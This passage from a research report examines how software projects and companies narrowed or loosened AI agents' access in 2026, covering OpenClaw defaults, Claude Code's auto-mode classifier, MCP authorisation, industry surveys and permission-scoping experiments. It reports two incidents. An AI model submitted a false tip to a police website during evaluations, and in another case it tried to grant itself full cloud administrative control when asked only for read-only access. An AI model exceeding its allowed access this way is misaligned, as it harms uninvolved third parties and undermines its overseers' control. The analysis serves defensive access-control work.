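Around 8 March, version 2026.3.7 replaced the narrower default for new local installations with the coding profile. OpenClaw (2026) listed this under "Fixes", although the project had announced that default as a deliberate change only days before.

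After the reversal, new users probably had slightly less access than new users in February. Before March, the set-up program stored no profile, which seems to have left every tool available. The code change behind the reversal, OpenClaw's *fix*, also rewrote the set-up guide to say that new installations would keep file and command tools "without forcing the unrestricted `full` profile". The same release stopped the agent from silently falling back to permissive defaults when it couldn't read its settings.

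People who installed OpenClaw during those five days may have kept the narrow set of tools for much longer. The set-up program had written the "messaging" profile into their settings, and the new version did not change stored profiles because it could not distinguish those chosen by a person from those written by the set-up program.

### Expectation or dependence

The restriction applied to new installations, so this was not a case of users defending access their work relied on. People who had just installed the agent had no workflows to break, but they could still be disappointed, because they wanted it to carry out tasks and it only talked about them.

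CoClaw described three kinds of unhappy user. Experienced users complained, changed the setting and carried on. Newcomers concluded that the product was mostly talk. People introducing OpenClaw to colleagues had to interrupt their demonstrations to explain why it couldn't act yet. Only the experienced users are likely to have depended on the old access, and they could also restore it most easily.

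Some established users probably lost access they relied on. The original code change, OpenClaw's *feat(onboarding)!: default tools profile to messaging*, stored the messaging profile only if the settings file had no profile, and it included a test that an existing choice of "full" survived. But many established users had presumably never chosen a profile, because they had never needed to. If they ran the set-up program again, it would have given them the messaging profile, as it did for new users.

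In a request for help titled *giving agent exec perms*, bulldog20630405 (2026) wrote that an agent could no longer run simple commands for listing and searching files, even though they were already on its approved list. The agent's settings showed that it was using the messaging profile. The reply explained that an agent's profile determines whether it has a command tool at all, so the approved list makes no difference without one.

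The other request, *Allowed tools in new version*, came from Pablopvsky (2026), who had wiped an agent's set-up and installed the latest version. The agent kept its long-term memory in an outside database and needed to run a particular program to reach it. Under OpenClaw's rule this was a new installation, but the owner already depended on the access. Grandfathering by installation therefore misses people who reinstall. A project could identify many of them by asking during set-up whether they had used the agent before.

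Nobody has counted how many of the complaints came from such people. Some may not have concerned the March default. The forum already had a thread about refused commands two months earlier, and CoClaw later warned that disabled plugins could cause similar symptoms.

The design of the restriction may have mattered as much as expectation or dependence. The messaging profile removed the tools, so the agent couldn't ask its user for permission to read one file. Even a user who wanted to allow only that file had to discover that profiles existed, find the right setting and grant the whole coding set of tools.

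Anderson's theory of software markets explains the reversal better than workflow dependence does. A young product is trying to win new users, who judge it by what it does in the first ten minutes. A default that protects them but makes the agent look useless hurts the project's growth, even if it breaks no existing work.

### The prompts go too

OpenClaw tightened other controls in version 2026.3.31, at the end of March (OpenClaw, 2026). The agent now blocked plugin installations if its built-in scan found dangerous code or failed to finish, unless the user explicitly overrode the block. Commands on other devices connected to the agent stayed off until the user approved them. Tasks triggered by those devices also had access to fewer tools, and OpenClaw warned that some existing automations might need adjusting.

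About two days later, version 2026.4.2 began running commands without approval prompts by default. OpenClaw (2026) called this "YOLO mode" (short for "you only live once") and listed it as an ordinary change without giving a reason. The same version fixed some local commands that had been failing since the previous release. Frustration with the new controls might have encouraged the project to drop the prompts, but the release notes don't connect the two.

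The March restriction took effect through the set-up program, so it mostly reached new installations. The April change loosened a default that the software checks whenever it runs a command, so it appears to have reached every upgraded installation whose owner had not set a policy. This difference makes sense within a single release, because a looser default is less likely to break anyone's work and there is little reason to exempt existing users from it. But a project that exempts existing users from restrictions and gives everyone the relaxations will drift towards broad access over many releases, even if it makes as many restrictions as relaxations.

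By the end of May, OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* had conceded that running everything without prompts was "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use" and introduced an optional auto mode. In auto mode, a command on the approved list runs immediately. For any other command, a second AI model receives a short description that includes the command and the folder and machine where it would run. The model can allow a low-risk command once. If it is unsure, runs out of time or finds text in the command meant to influence its decision, OpenClaw asks a person.

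OpenClaw said it would consider making this mode the default for more users if it proved useful, but added, "We are not changing the default today."

OpenClaw version 2026.8.1 in August added four permission modes that users can choose for each session. Read-only mode refuses commands, guarded mode sends unapproved ones to a person, workspace mode sends them to the AI reviewer, and full mode, which only administrators can select, runs them unchecked. However, *v2026.8.1* (OpenClaw, 2026) described the modes as "nonretroactive", so existing sessions kept their policies.

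By October, anyone who set nothing still got full access, according to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*. When OpenClaw moved existing sessions to the new modes, it made those with an old restrictive setting read-only or guarded. It took care not to convert old full-access settings into new grants of full access, and instead deleted them so that those sessions followed the owner's general configuration. But if that configuration was empty, the session presumably ended up with full access anyway.

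| Date (2026) | Change | Who it reached |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 March | Messaging tools only | New installations |
| About 8 March | File and command tools restored | New installations |
| About 31 March | Dangerous plugins blocked, commands on other devices off until approved | Installations that upgraded |
| About 2 April | Commands run without prompts | Apparently every upgraded installation with no policy of its own |
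| By the end of May | AI reviewer for commands | People who chose it |
| August | Four permission modes | Sessions where somebody chose one |

The block on dangerous plugins didn't last either. By September, OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* described no built-in blocking of dangerous code during installation. Instead, OpenClaw warned about plugins from unfamiliar sources and let owners add their own check. Connected devices still needed approval, but only once per device, whereas a scan can interrupt any installation. That may be why OpenClaw kept device approval and dropped the block.

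OpenClaw kept improving its controls but left its default access broad. In October, owners could restrict an agent far more precisely than in February. But if they never opened the settings, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, which had not been the default in February.

### How auto mode replaced Claude Code's prompts

Claude Code started with the opposite default, which was to ask the user about every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automatic check on 24 March as a preview for one type of business plan. In early June, Anthropic (2026) let customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms switch it on. It became generally available on 10 July and was the default for new sessions on individual and small-team plans from 14 August, 20 weeks after the preview.

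By then Anthropic had evidence that the classifier stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did. It still had to deal with the settings users had accumulated under the old system, and did so in three ways.

Anyone who had chosen a starting mode kept it. Anthropic might ask them once whether they wanted to switch, but they could decline. Defaults set by an organisation's administrator didn't change either. This let cautious developers keep approving everything themselves, but it also let developers whose sessions started in bypass mode keep working with no checks at all.

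Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules for shell commands, Python programs, and scripts run through a package manager, a tool that installs and runs software components. A rule that allows only the command "npm test", which runs a project's tests, stays in force.

In June, nearly half of command-line users had a broad allow-rule, which let the commands it covered run with no check. For those who had never chosen a starting mode, the August default added a classifier to check the same commands. Anthropic hasn't reported how many existing users this late restriction affected, but the figures suggest it was many.

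In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for its Enterprise plan and for cloud platforms to give administrators time to review it, and said it planned to make it the default there within about a month. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan and provider in current versions of Claude Code. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start with manual approval. Unattended automated runs also start with manual approval, and any action that needs approval fails unless someone has allowed it in advance.

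Users had less reason to resist this restriction than OpenClaw's, because most of their work continued as before. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, found that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions. In those sessions, the agent could often find a safer method or ask the user. Under OpenClaw's messaging profile, every request that needed a file or a command failed.

Anthropic also compensated users for losing the use of their broad rules by removing most of the prompts those rules were meant to avoid. Fernandez and Rodrik warned that losers from a reform may not trust a promise to compensate them later, but these users were compensated in the same session.

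Once the classifier was in place, Anthropic could add restrictions without asking users to rewrite their settings. One later version began blocking attempts to collect credentials from a cloud server's internal metadata address, which Amazon has spent years trying to secure on its customers' servers. Another blocked links to public sharing sites when the link itself contained the shared content. If a company legitimately needs to allow some of these actions, its administrator can describe the environment in the settings, and the classifier takes that into account.

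In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code used to read files outside the project folder without a prompt. A newer version asks the first time it tries to read one, and the user can allow all such reads, block them from then on, or decide only for that read. The agent keeps working whatever the user answers. This avoids the main fault in OpenClaw's messaging profile, because the user gets the choice when the access is needed and doesn't have to know that a setting exists. Some users will presumably allow everything, as they did with the old prompts.

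Auto mode does not narrow the agent's underlying permissions. Anthropic describes an internal session in which a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode's classifier blocked the action because it exceeded the request. The session's credentials were presumably broad enough to grant that role, and blocking the action would not have changed them. If the classifier misses something, or the user switches to bypass mode, the agent can use all of that access.

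Auto mode therefore succeeded as a late addition that controls what agents do, but it does little about the harder problem of tokens that grant broad access. A team with a good classifier may even have less reason to spend a day replacing its tokens.

### Adding authorisation to the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) partly governs the tokens. Anthropic released it in November 2024 without standard authorisation, a way for a server to establish what a particular agent may do, so each developer had to invent one or ask users to paste in a key.

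A March 2025 revision of the protocol added authorisation based on OAuth, the token system that Microsoft also chose for Exchange Online. In June 2025, the protocol's maintainers required agents' software to specify which server a token was for, so that a malicious server couldn't reuse it elsewhere. A revision that November let a server request more scopes when a task needed them, so an agent could begin with read access and request write access later. This addresses the problem of the narrow GitHub token that failed at the next task.

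But authorisation remained optional, and the rules applied to servers that agents reach over the web. A server running on the user's own computer was supposed to take its credentials from the local settings, often a long-lived token that somebody had pasted there. The developer's classic GitHub token could keep working as before.

Astrix Security, which sells tools for managing the credentials of agents and other software, examined more than 5,200 open-source servers in 2025. It reported that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived keys or tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures date from about seven months after the protocol added authorisation, so adoption may have risen considerably since. They also understate the protocol's success, because many open-source servers run locally, where it didn't call for OAuth.

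The maintainers had little power to make developers add authorisation. Google could stop publishing updates to old Android apps, but anyone can write or run one of these servers without permission. Making authorisation optional avoided breaking existing servers, but it also left their developers with no deadline for adding it.

A server that adopts OAuth can still request every scope at the first sign-in. If the user approves, the agent gets a properly issued token that is as broad as the old one. Slack's migration tool had the same weakness because it ticked every permission in advance.

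### Anthropic takes its evaluations off the live internet

AI companies also give their own agents broad access. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but that month suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which test what its models can do and how they behave.

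In one of the incidents, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police had marked it as spam, but they told Fortune that taking two months to detect and report it was "unacceptable". This is a clear example of an externality, because Anthropic gained from realistic tests while the police, who hadn't agreed to take part in any evaluation, had to deal with the false tip.

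The suspension came late, after actions on real sites, but it covered every internal evaluation, including those that had caused no trouble. Anthropic could decide for itself which tests to postpone or redesign, without having to persuade customers or wait for outside developers.

The suspension probably makes evaluations less realistic. Those that depend on live websites have to stop or use copies, and a model may behave differently on a copy. A company could therefore learn less about how its agents behave in the world, though the loss is hard to measure. The suspension applied to evaluations, even though some of the incidents had occurred in other internal use. Product teams might object more strongly than evaluation teams if a similar ban stopped the agents they use for everyday work.

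Anthropic could end the suspension by restoring access only for the evaluations that need it, and only to the sites they need, which would leave a narrower default than before. Restoring all access would make the episode more like what happened with OpenClaw in March.

### Access withdrawn and access never given

Business Insider reported in October 2026 that some early adopters of personal agents had revoked the agents' access. These people had presumably thought the agents were worth trying, and they had the same opportunity as anyone else to build routines around them.

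These owners were in an unusually good position to change their minds. Each owner both enjoyed the convenience and bore the risk to their own email or files, and stopping the agent did not interrupt anyone else's work.

A few people in a news story can't show how often users withdraw an agent's broad access. Journalists have reason to look for people who changed their minds, since those who keep an agent connected for years are less newsworthy. But the cases do show that broad access isn't always irreversible once somebody has used it.

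JPMorgan Chase restricted outside AI agents before its customers came to depend on them. CNBC reported in October 2026 that the bank refuses to let these agents act in customers' accounts. Because the bank controls the accounts, it can apply the same rule to every company's agent.

In the earlier cost formula, the number of established workflows that such a rule breaks is close to zero. If JPMorgan had allowed agents in for two years before adopting the rule, it would have had to find out which customers used an agent to pay their rent, warn them and help them switch, and some customers would have missed payments.

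Refusing access early also has a drawback, though a less visible one. Some customers who would benefit from an agent that moved money before an account went overdrawn don't get one. OpenClaw's newcomers also show that people can resent not having something they have never had, if they believe it is what the product is for. Few people today open a bank account to have an agent move their money. If rival banks let agents pay bills and customers begin to expect it, JPMorgan may face pressure to loosen its rule, but it could then grant one narrow permission at a time.

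## Surveys of organisations that already run agents

JPMorgan's refusal and OpenClaw's reversal are well documented, but two cases can't show how most organisations handle agents' access. In 2026, several companies published surveys of security leaders whose organisations use agents or similar AI tools. Most of these companies sell access controls and benefit from alarming results. Respondents have interests too, since a head of security may want a bigger budget or may not want to admit losing track of something.

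### Too much access, or just enough?

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 people in January 2026 for *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026). Aembit, which sells access management for software, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 74% agreed that AI agents often receive more access than necessary. The Alliance's summary, *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), adds that only 18% based an agent's access on the agent's own permissions. Respondents more commonly relied on preset rules, a shared account or the permissions of whoever made the request.

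A later survey seems to contradict this. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, questioned 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for agents. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed.

The wording may explain part of the difference. The Alliance's statement was about AI agents in general, while Cequence's respondents were judging their own, and people may think of excess access as other companies' problem. Cequence also reported that only 33% set up agents with least privilege, and that the rest used broad standing permissions that they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. At least 61% of all respondents must therefore have been confident about agents they hadn't restricted in this way.

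Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 decision-makers at American and British organisations and found a similar gap. Poireault (2026) reported in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* that 91% were confident they could see which agents were active and what they could reach, but only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access. Only 43% had completed a thorough permissions review before deploying AI tools such as Microsoft's Copilot.

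In October, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) described a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. When asked broadly, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. In all three surveys, respondents gave much less reassuring answers to specific questions than to general ones, and the specific answers are probably the better guide.

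Teleport, which sells access controls for computer infrastructure, had a research firm interview 205 infrastructure security leaders by telephone in December 2025 for *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026). They all worked in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. Seventy per cent said their AI systems had more access than a human would get for the same task, although most of those said only slightly more.

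| Survey | Respondents | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance and Aembit | 228 | Do agents often get more access than necessary? | 74% agreed |
| Cequence | 202 | Are you confident that your agents don't have more access than they need? | 94% yes |
| Teleport | 205 | Does your AI have more access than a human doing the same task? | 70% yes |
| Syskit | 327 | Did you thoroughly review permissions before deploying AI tools? | 43% yes |
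| Zorz | 1,100 | Does AI now take actions that needed human approval a year ago? | 70% yes |

The broadest kinds of access seem to be less common. In Syskit's survey, only 9% let an agent inherit the full permissions of the person who deployed it. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives by a company that sells identity management, found that 21% used shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions for agents. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) found that agents had write access to email in 40% of organisations and to code repositories in 25%, but to identity providers, the systems that control everyone's logins, in only 8%. Early access therefore often seems broader than necessary but not unlimited.

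### What Teleport's comparison can't show

Teleport also found that 76% of organisations that gave their AI systems more access than needed had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to what the task required. In a post on Teleport's website, Pitts (2026) concluded that limiting access in this way could make incidents up to 4.5 times rarer.

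The gap is too large to be chance. Teleport doesn't give the size of each group, but 59% of all respondents reported an incident, which implies about 146 organisations in the first group and 59 in the second. The 17% therefore represents only about ten organisations. Sampling error could put the true figure between about 9% and 29%, but even 29% is far below 76%.

The meaning of the two groups is less clear. Their estimated sizes closely match the 70% who said their AI had more access than a human and the 30% who didn't. If Teleport used that question to form the groups, "least privilege" is too generous a label for the second group. Oso found that workers used only 4% of their permissions, so an AI system with the same access as a worker could still have far more access than it needs.

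The two groups probably also differed in how much they used AI. If every AI system had a 10% chance of causing an incident, whatever its permissions, an organisation with two systems would have a 19% chance of at least one incident, and an organisation with 14 would have a 77% chance. If heavy users of AI also tend to grant more access, these invented numbers nearly reproduce Teleport's result, even though access has no effect in this example.

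Pitts explains another of Teleport's findings in a similar way. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Pitts suggests that the confident ones were more likely to have deployed complex agents that they hadn't yet secured. This correlation doesn't show that becoming less confident would prevent incidents, and the evidence that restricting access prevents them is also correlational.

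Good management could produce the same pattern. A company that limits its agents' access probably also tests changes before they go live and trains its staff. These habits could prevent incidents even if the limits did nothing.

Differences in detection could easily explain part of the gap. A company that studies its logs is more likely to notice both an incident and an agent with unnecessary access, while one that never looks may report neither. The 59% with an incident also includes 24 percentage points of suspected but unproven cases. But detection rates would have to differ extremely to explain the whole gap. If 80% of companies in both groups had really had an incident, 95% of those affected would have to notice it in the group reporting unnecessary access, compared with only 21% in the other group.

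Incidents may also have influenced the answers about access. After an agent deletes a database, its owners can easily agree that it shouldn't have had permission to, which would exaggerate the gap. But a company that narrowed access after an incident would appear in the second group with that incident still on its record, which would make restriction look less effective than it was.

Teleport calls excess access the most predictive factor of incidents it found, ahead of industry, maturity and confidence. But it reports each factor without holding the others constant. Incident rates ranged from 84% in financial services to 36% in media and entertainment, so industry could matter a lot. With 205 organisations in seven industries, the low-access group would average only about eight organisations per industry, which is too few for a useful comparison.

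The case for restricting agents doesn't depend on this survey. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, a token limited to one repository would have kept the private data out of reach even if the planted text still fooled the agent. Counting incidents is therefore an imperfect test of least privilege, which may do more to limit the damage from an incident than to prevent it. A company could measure both effects by narrowing access for a randomly chosen half of a set of similar agents.

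### Why employees get round restrictions

The best evidence on how staff respond to restrictions comes from research that predates AI agents. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The interviews suggested that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of complying, both for themselves and for the company, and will put only a limited amount of effort into security. The researchers called this limit the compliance budget.

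In the lecture slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse adds that the effort of following security rules accumulates across tasks, and that how much effort a rule seems to take matters more than the measured effort. A new limit on an agent therefore draws on the same limited willingness to comply as every other security rule. Staff who already spend half an hour a day logging in, one of Sasse's examples, may refuse a limit that other people would accept.

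Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, described a situation much like that of an agent with a narrow token. They asked 1,256 employees of an energy company to imagine a group facing a deadline, in which some members lacked permission to open the files they needed and would have to wait about a week to get it. The most popular solution, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to the whole group. The same people rated this as the second-riskiest option. Many explained that missing the deadline would definitely have severe consequences, while breaking the rule only might cause harm.

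A year later, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) published *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, based on 118 interviews that probably came from the same company. The paper uses "shadow security" to mean the measures employees devise themselves when they care about security but feel they can't follow the official rules. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Thirty-eight had improvised because IT support or the process for granting access was too slow. One person described a colleague who used other people's logins for about four months and got proper access only when about to leave.

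It is hard to say how common such login-sharing was. In the 2013 paper, half of employees had shared passwords to give colleagues quick access, while in the 2014 paper, 13 of 118 people mentioned using colleagues' accounts. The later count is probably too low because the interviewers didn't press people to admit breaking rules. The interviewees were also volunteers, and those with a grievance about security may have been keener to take part.

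Managers often tolerated or encouraged the workarounds. In the 2014 interviews, 29 people said their managers decided who got access to data, but none of the three managers interviewed had received security training. The researchers argue that managers go along with workarounds because they, like their staff, value productivity more than security.

If a company narrows an agent's token, an employee could respond by giving the agent their own login. The agent might then have broader access than before, even though its official access is narrower. But in many of these examples, people broke the rules because permission took a week or more. A company that could grant a reasonable request within minutes might see much less of this, even with equally strict limits.

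### Whether refusal drives agents underground

In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's guide for heads of security, the company's deputy head of information security warns that refusing requests leads employees to use agents without approval (Clinton, 2026). The security team then has no records and usually no way to switch the agents off. Clinton also warns that approving everything without controls leads to incidents, and recommends approving agents under conditions that limit what they can do.

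Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in persuading security chiefs not to refuse them. The employee studies support the claim that people work around slow procedures, but they don't show that people also work around a clear refusal. Some employees will do without an agent if their company forbids it.

Okta likewise warns that blocking unapproved AI drives its use further underground, although its own survey doesn't test this. Extensive unapproved use was most common among organisations that were only starting to discover how their staff used AI and had no formal controls for agents (25%, against 13% of all respondents). These organisations were also more likely than average to put innovation ahead of security (61% against 48%), so it seems unlikely that they had blocked too much. Perhaps organisations with better controls also approve useful tools faster, which would fit Clinton's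 advice, but Okta doesn't report approval times.

Narrowing one permission also restricts employees much less than banning agents does. An employee who can still use an approved agent for most of their work has less reason to set up one in secret.

### Who pays for a restriction

The team that uses an agent bears most of the burden of restricting it, but much of the harm from an incident falls on customers and the rest of the company. Suppose a restriction would give a team 20 hours of extra work a year and would prevent an incident that has a 2% annual chance and would take up 5,000 hours. The company should expect to save 100 hours a year for those 20. But if only a tenth of the incident's hours would fall on the team, it should expect to save only 10 hours a year, so it has good reason to object.

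In the abstract of a 2009 paper, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that it can be rational for computer users to ignore security advice, because the effort of following it far outweighs the direct losses from attacks that it offers to prevent. Schneier (2009) reproduced the abstract in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*.

The team would have more reason to accept the restriction if it bore more of the harm from an incident. If it bore half in the example, it would expect to save 50 hours and should welcome the restriction. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome. In practice, he said, security becomes responsible by default when nobody else is named.

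Heads of security may also lack the backing to impose restrictions. Only 31% of Okta's respondents felt fully aligned with their board and senior executives on how much AI risk to accept. In the United States the figure was 12%, based on only about 43 people.

### Official advice to start narrow

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), the Australian edition of guidance that CISA and its partners issued in May 2026, describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". The organisation checks the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's work. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the purchasing agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments.

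The agencies advise organisations to increase an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and to roll them back in response to failures. They also recommend credentials that expire when a job is finished. These measures are easier to apply to a new agent. For an agent that others already rely on, the agencies suggest a design that keeps it partly working when some functions fail, but they don't explain how to decide which access to withdraw first.

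Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the co-authors, published its own advice that month. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes its recommendation to "start small" and apply governance from the beginning. In August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions, the centre issued interim advice on isolating agents, supervising them and tightly controlling their access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

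This advice came too late to shape many organisations' first deployments. In the October survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a live system without anyone checking its work, although the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks.

An agent that starts with a narrow role can end up with a broader one. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that helps staff respond to technical failures. It could read system logs, post in Slack and draft a report, but it couldn't change code. In November 2025, Anthropic gave it a newer model without changing its tools or permissions. During one incident, the agent found the cause before any human arrived and posted a Slack request for a second agent, which could write code, to prepare a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

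Clinton presents this as a success for the controls, since the agent stayed within its permissions and a human still had to approve the change. But a better model was enough for agents to start making such requests to one another, and the requests have since become a regular part of how Anthropic handles incidents. As Hyrum's law would predict, stopping agents from messaging one another would now disrupt a way of working that nobody had planned when the company granted the access.

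### The question the surveys leave out

None of these surveys reports how many organisations tried to narrow the access of an agent already in use, or how many of those attempts failed. Readers can't work out either number from how many organisations restrict access today. Suppose 30 of 100 organisations give their agents narrow access. Those 30 may have started that way, and the other 70 may never have tried to change. Or all 100 may have started with broad access and tried to narrow it, and 70 failed. A survey of current access would give the same result in both cases, but only the second would show that controls are hard to add late.

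Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, comes closest to describing failed attempts to restrict agents. Nandakumara told Zorz that organisations find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that "no one wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful". They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". This is one person's opinion, and Illumio sells security products. The remarks also suggest that many organisations never try to restrict their agents, possibly because they fear disruption or have other priorities.

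Okta asked about the biggest barriers to securing AI. The most common answer was a lack of visibility into AI identities (48%), followed by limits on budget and staff (39%) and poor communication between AI and security teams (33%). Resistance from users was not among the leading answers. This is some evidence that dependence is not the main obstacle, though a head of security may not know about users who quietly work around controls.

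Neglect is clearer in abandoned projects. SecurityBrief UK reported that, in Cequence's survey, 31% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, and that their credentials might still be active. No regular work depends on an abandoned pilot, so if it still has access, that is probably because nobody removed it. A separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance for the company Token Security also found weak practices for retiring agents.

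A company that can cut off an agent may still be unable to narrow its access. In Okta's survey, 55% said they could revoke an agent's access within hours of a breach. The Alliance points out in its summary of the Aembit survey that revoking a token or shutting down the machine stops the activity but doesn't necessarily refine the agent's permissions. If the agent does useful work, someone will probably want to turn it back on, and the company will still have to decide what the agent should be able to reach.

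A better survey would ask organisations whether, in the past year, they had removed a permission from an agent in regular use, whether any work failed as a result, and whether they restored the permission. It should also ask the agent's users whether they found another way to do the job, since the head of security may not know that the agent now runs on somebody's personal login.

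## Tests of ways to narrow an agent's access without stopping its work

Companies would have less reason to put off restricting their agents if restrictions broke less work. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 try to reduce this disruption by granting access for one task at a time, charging agents for the access they hold, steering their choice of tools, or cutting access only when something looks wrong. The evidence for these designs ranges from controlled experiments to a worked example.

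### Computing permissions from the task

Companies usually grant access by role because nobody has time to issue an employee new permissions for every task. But an agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and predict which permissions the agent will need. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested this in September with 600 tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task had a label listing the fewest permissions it required from a set of 15, which included reading a database and emailing someone outside the company.

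Noyan's design has three layers. A role ceiling lists everything a department may use. A classifier, here a small language model, reads the task's text and predicts which permissions the task needs. A set of rules then removes dangerous combinations, such as permission to both read a database and send web requests. The agent receives credentials only for the remaining permissions, so an attacker who takes control of it can't use any others.

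Noyan weighted each of the 15 permissions from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31 points. Compared with granting everything, the role ceiling removed 27.9% of those points, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. Even a perfect system couldn't remove 100%, because the tasks need some access. On its own, the classifier granted an average of 4.9 points per task, of which about 0.5 were unnecessary, so it removed about 98% of the access that tasks didn't need.

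It also removed access that they did need. With the ceiling and classifier together, 23 of the 100 test tasks lacked at least one necessary permission. Noyan had committed beforehand to a standard for real use, under which fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission. Precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that tasks really needed, had to be at least 0.90. No version of the classifier met both conditions:

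| Classifier | Precision | Tasks lacking a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's standard | At least 0.90 | Under 10% |
| Small model, recommended setting | 0.915 | 21% |
| Small model, strictest setting | 0.941 | 27% |
| Small model, with a fixed list for outside email | 0.940 | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, standard setting | 0.842 | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest setting | 0.697 | 10% |

Because the test included only 100 tasks, the true failure rate for the ceiling and classifier together could be from about 16% to 32%, and even 16% misses the standard. Longer jobs would be interrupted more often. If a workflow consisted of five such tasks, each with an independent 77% chance of getting everything it needed, only 27% of workflows would run without interruption.

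Noyan expects that when a task lacks a permission, it will either fail or prompt the user for it. Prompting is better, but almost a quarter of tasks would need a prompt, and Claude Code's users approve nearly every prompt they see. The missing permissions were spread fairly evenly across 12 of the 15, so fixing one or two wouldn't solve the problem.

The rules against dangerous combinations made no difference while the classifier worked. Noyan also simulated a classifier failure by applying the rules directly to each department's role ceiling. This cut three departments' access by 11.5% to 13.6%, but it blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of those in data and analytics. Only one of the 57 tasks used both halves of the forbidden pair. An agent could lose web access because its department could also read uploaded files, even if the task involved no uploads.

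A check made when the agent tries to use the second half of a pair should avoid nearly all of these failures, but Noyan hasn't tested one. Surapani and colleagues name the lack of such checks as one of the two main unresolved gaps in controlling agents. The other is the lack of limits on the combined effect of a series of individually permitted actions.

All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the evaluation measured how much access the design withheld, not how many attacks it stopped. An attacker who could alter a task's text might get the classifier to grant more access. Noyan also trained and tested the classifier on the same six departments, so it might do worse in others.

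### Narrowing tools at each step

It is hard to predict what an agent will need to repair a build before anyone knows why the build is failing. Two other systems adjust access as the work proceeds. Progent, from 2025, applies a policy to each tool call. Parkinson and colleagues explain that it can narrow the policy automatically but needs approval to expand it. AgenTRIM, from 2026, restricts which tools the agent can see at each step, according to Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*

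Waiting to set permissions until the agent has read the error message makes it clearer whether the agent needs to edit one file or change a server's settings. But by then the agent may also have read an attacker's text. Noyan's classifier avoids this by fixing the permissions before the agent opens anything. Progent's approval step gives some protection because planted text can't expand the policy unless a person agrees, but people often do agree, as Yan's participants did.

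Both systems should be fairly easy to add to an existing agent, because they act on its tools and tool calls and don't require a company to replace the agent's token. But the token stays as broad as before, as it does under Claude Code's auto mode, so anyone who gets hold of it can ignore the limits.

### Charging for access

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege", in which access costs more the more powerful it is and the longer an agent holds it. The proposal is untested, and its numbers come from a worked example with parameters chosen for illustration.

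Each agent has a baseline, the small set of permissions it always holds. Its owner also sets an envelope, the most the agent may hold without a change of policy. Within the envelope, the agent can borrow permissions on a lease that ends automatically. Each lease uses points for every minute it lasts, drawn from a budget that refills over time. A ceiling forbids certain combinations of permissions, no matter how much of the budget remains.

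In the example, reading has a power of 1, writing has a power of 3, and administering, which means changing settings or who may do what, has a power of 9. The program that issues credentials adds up the power of everything the agent has borrowed and multiplies the total by

1 / (1 − φ)

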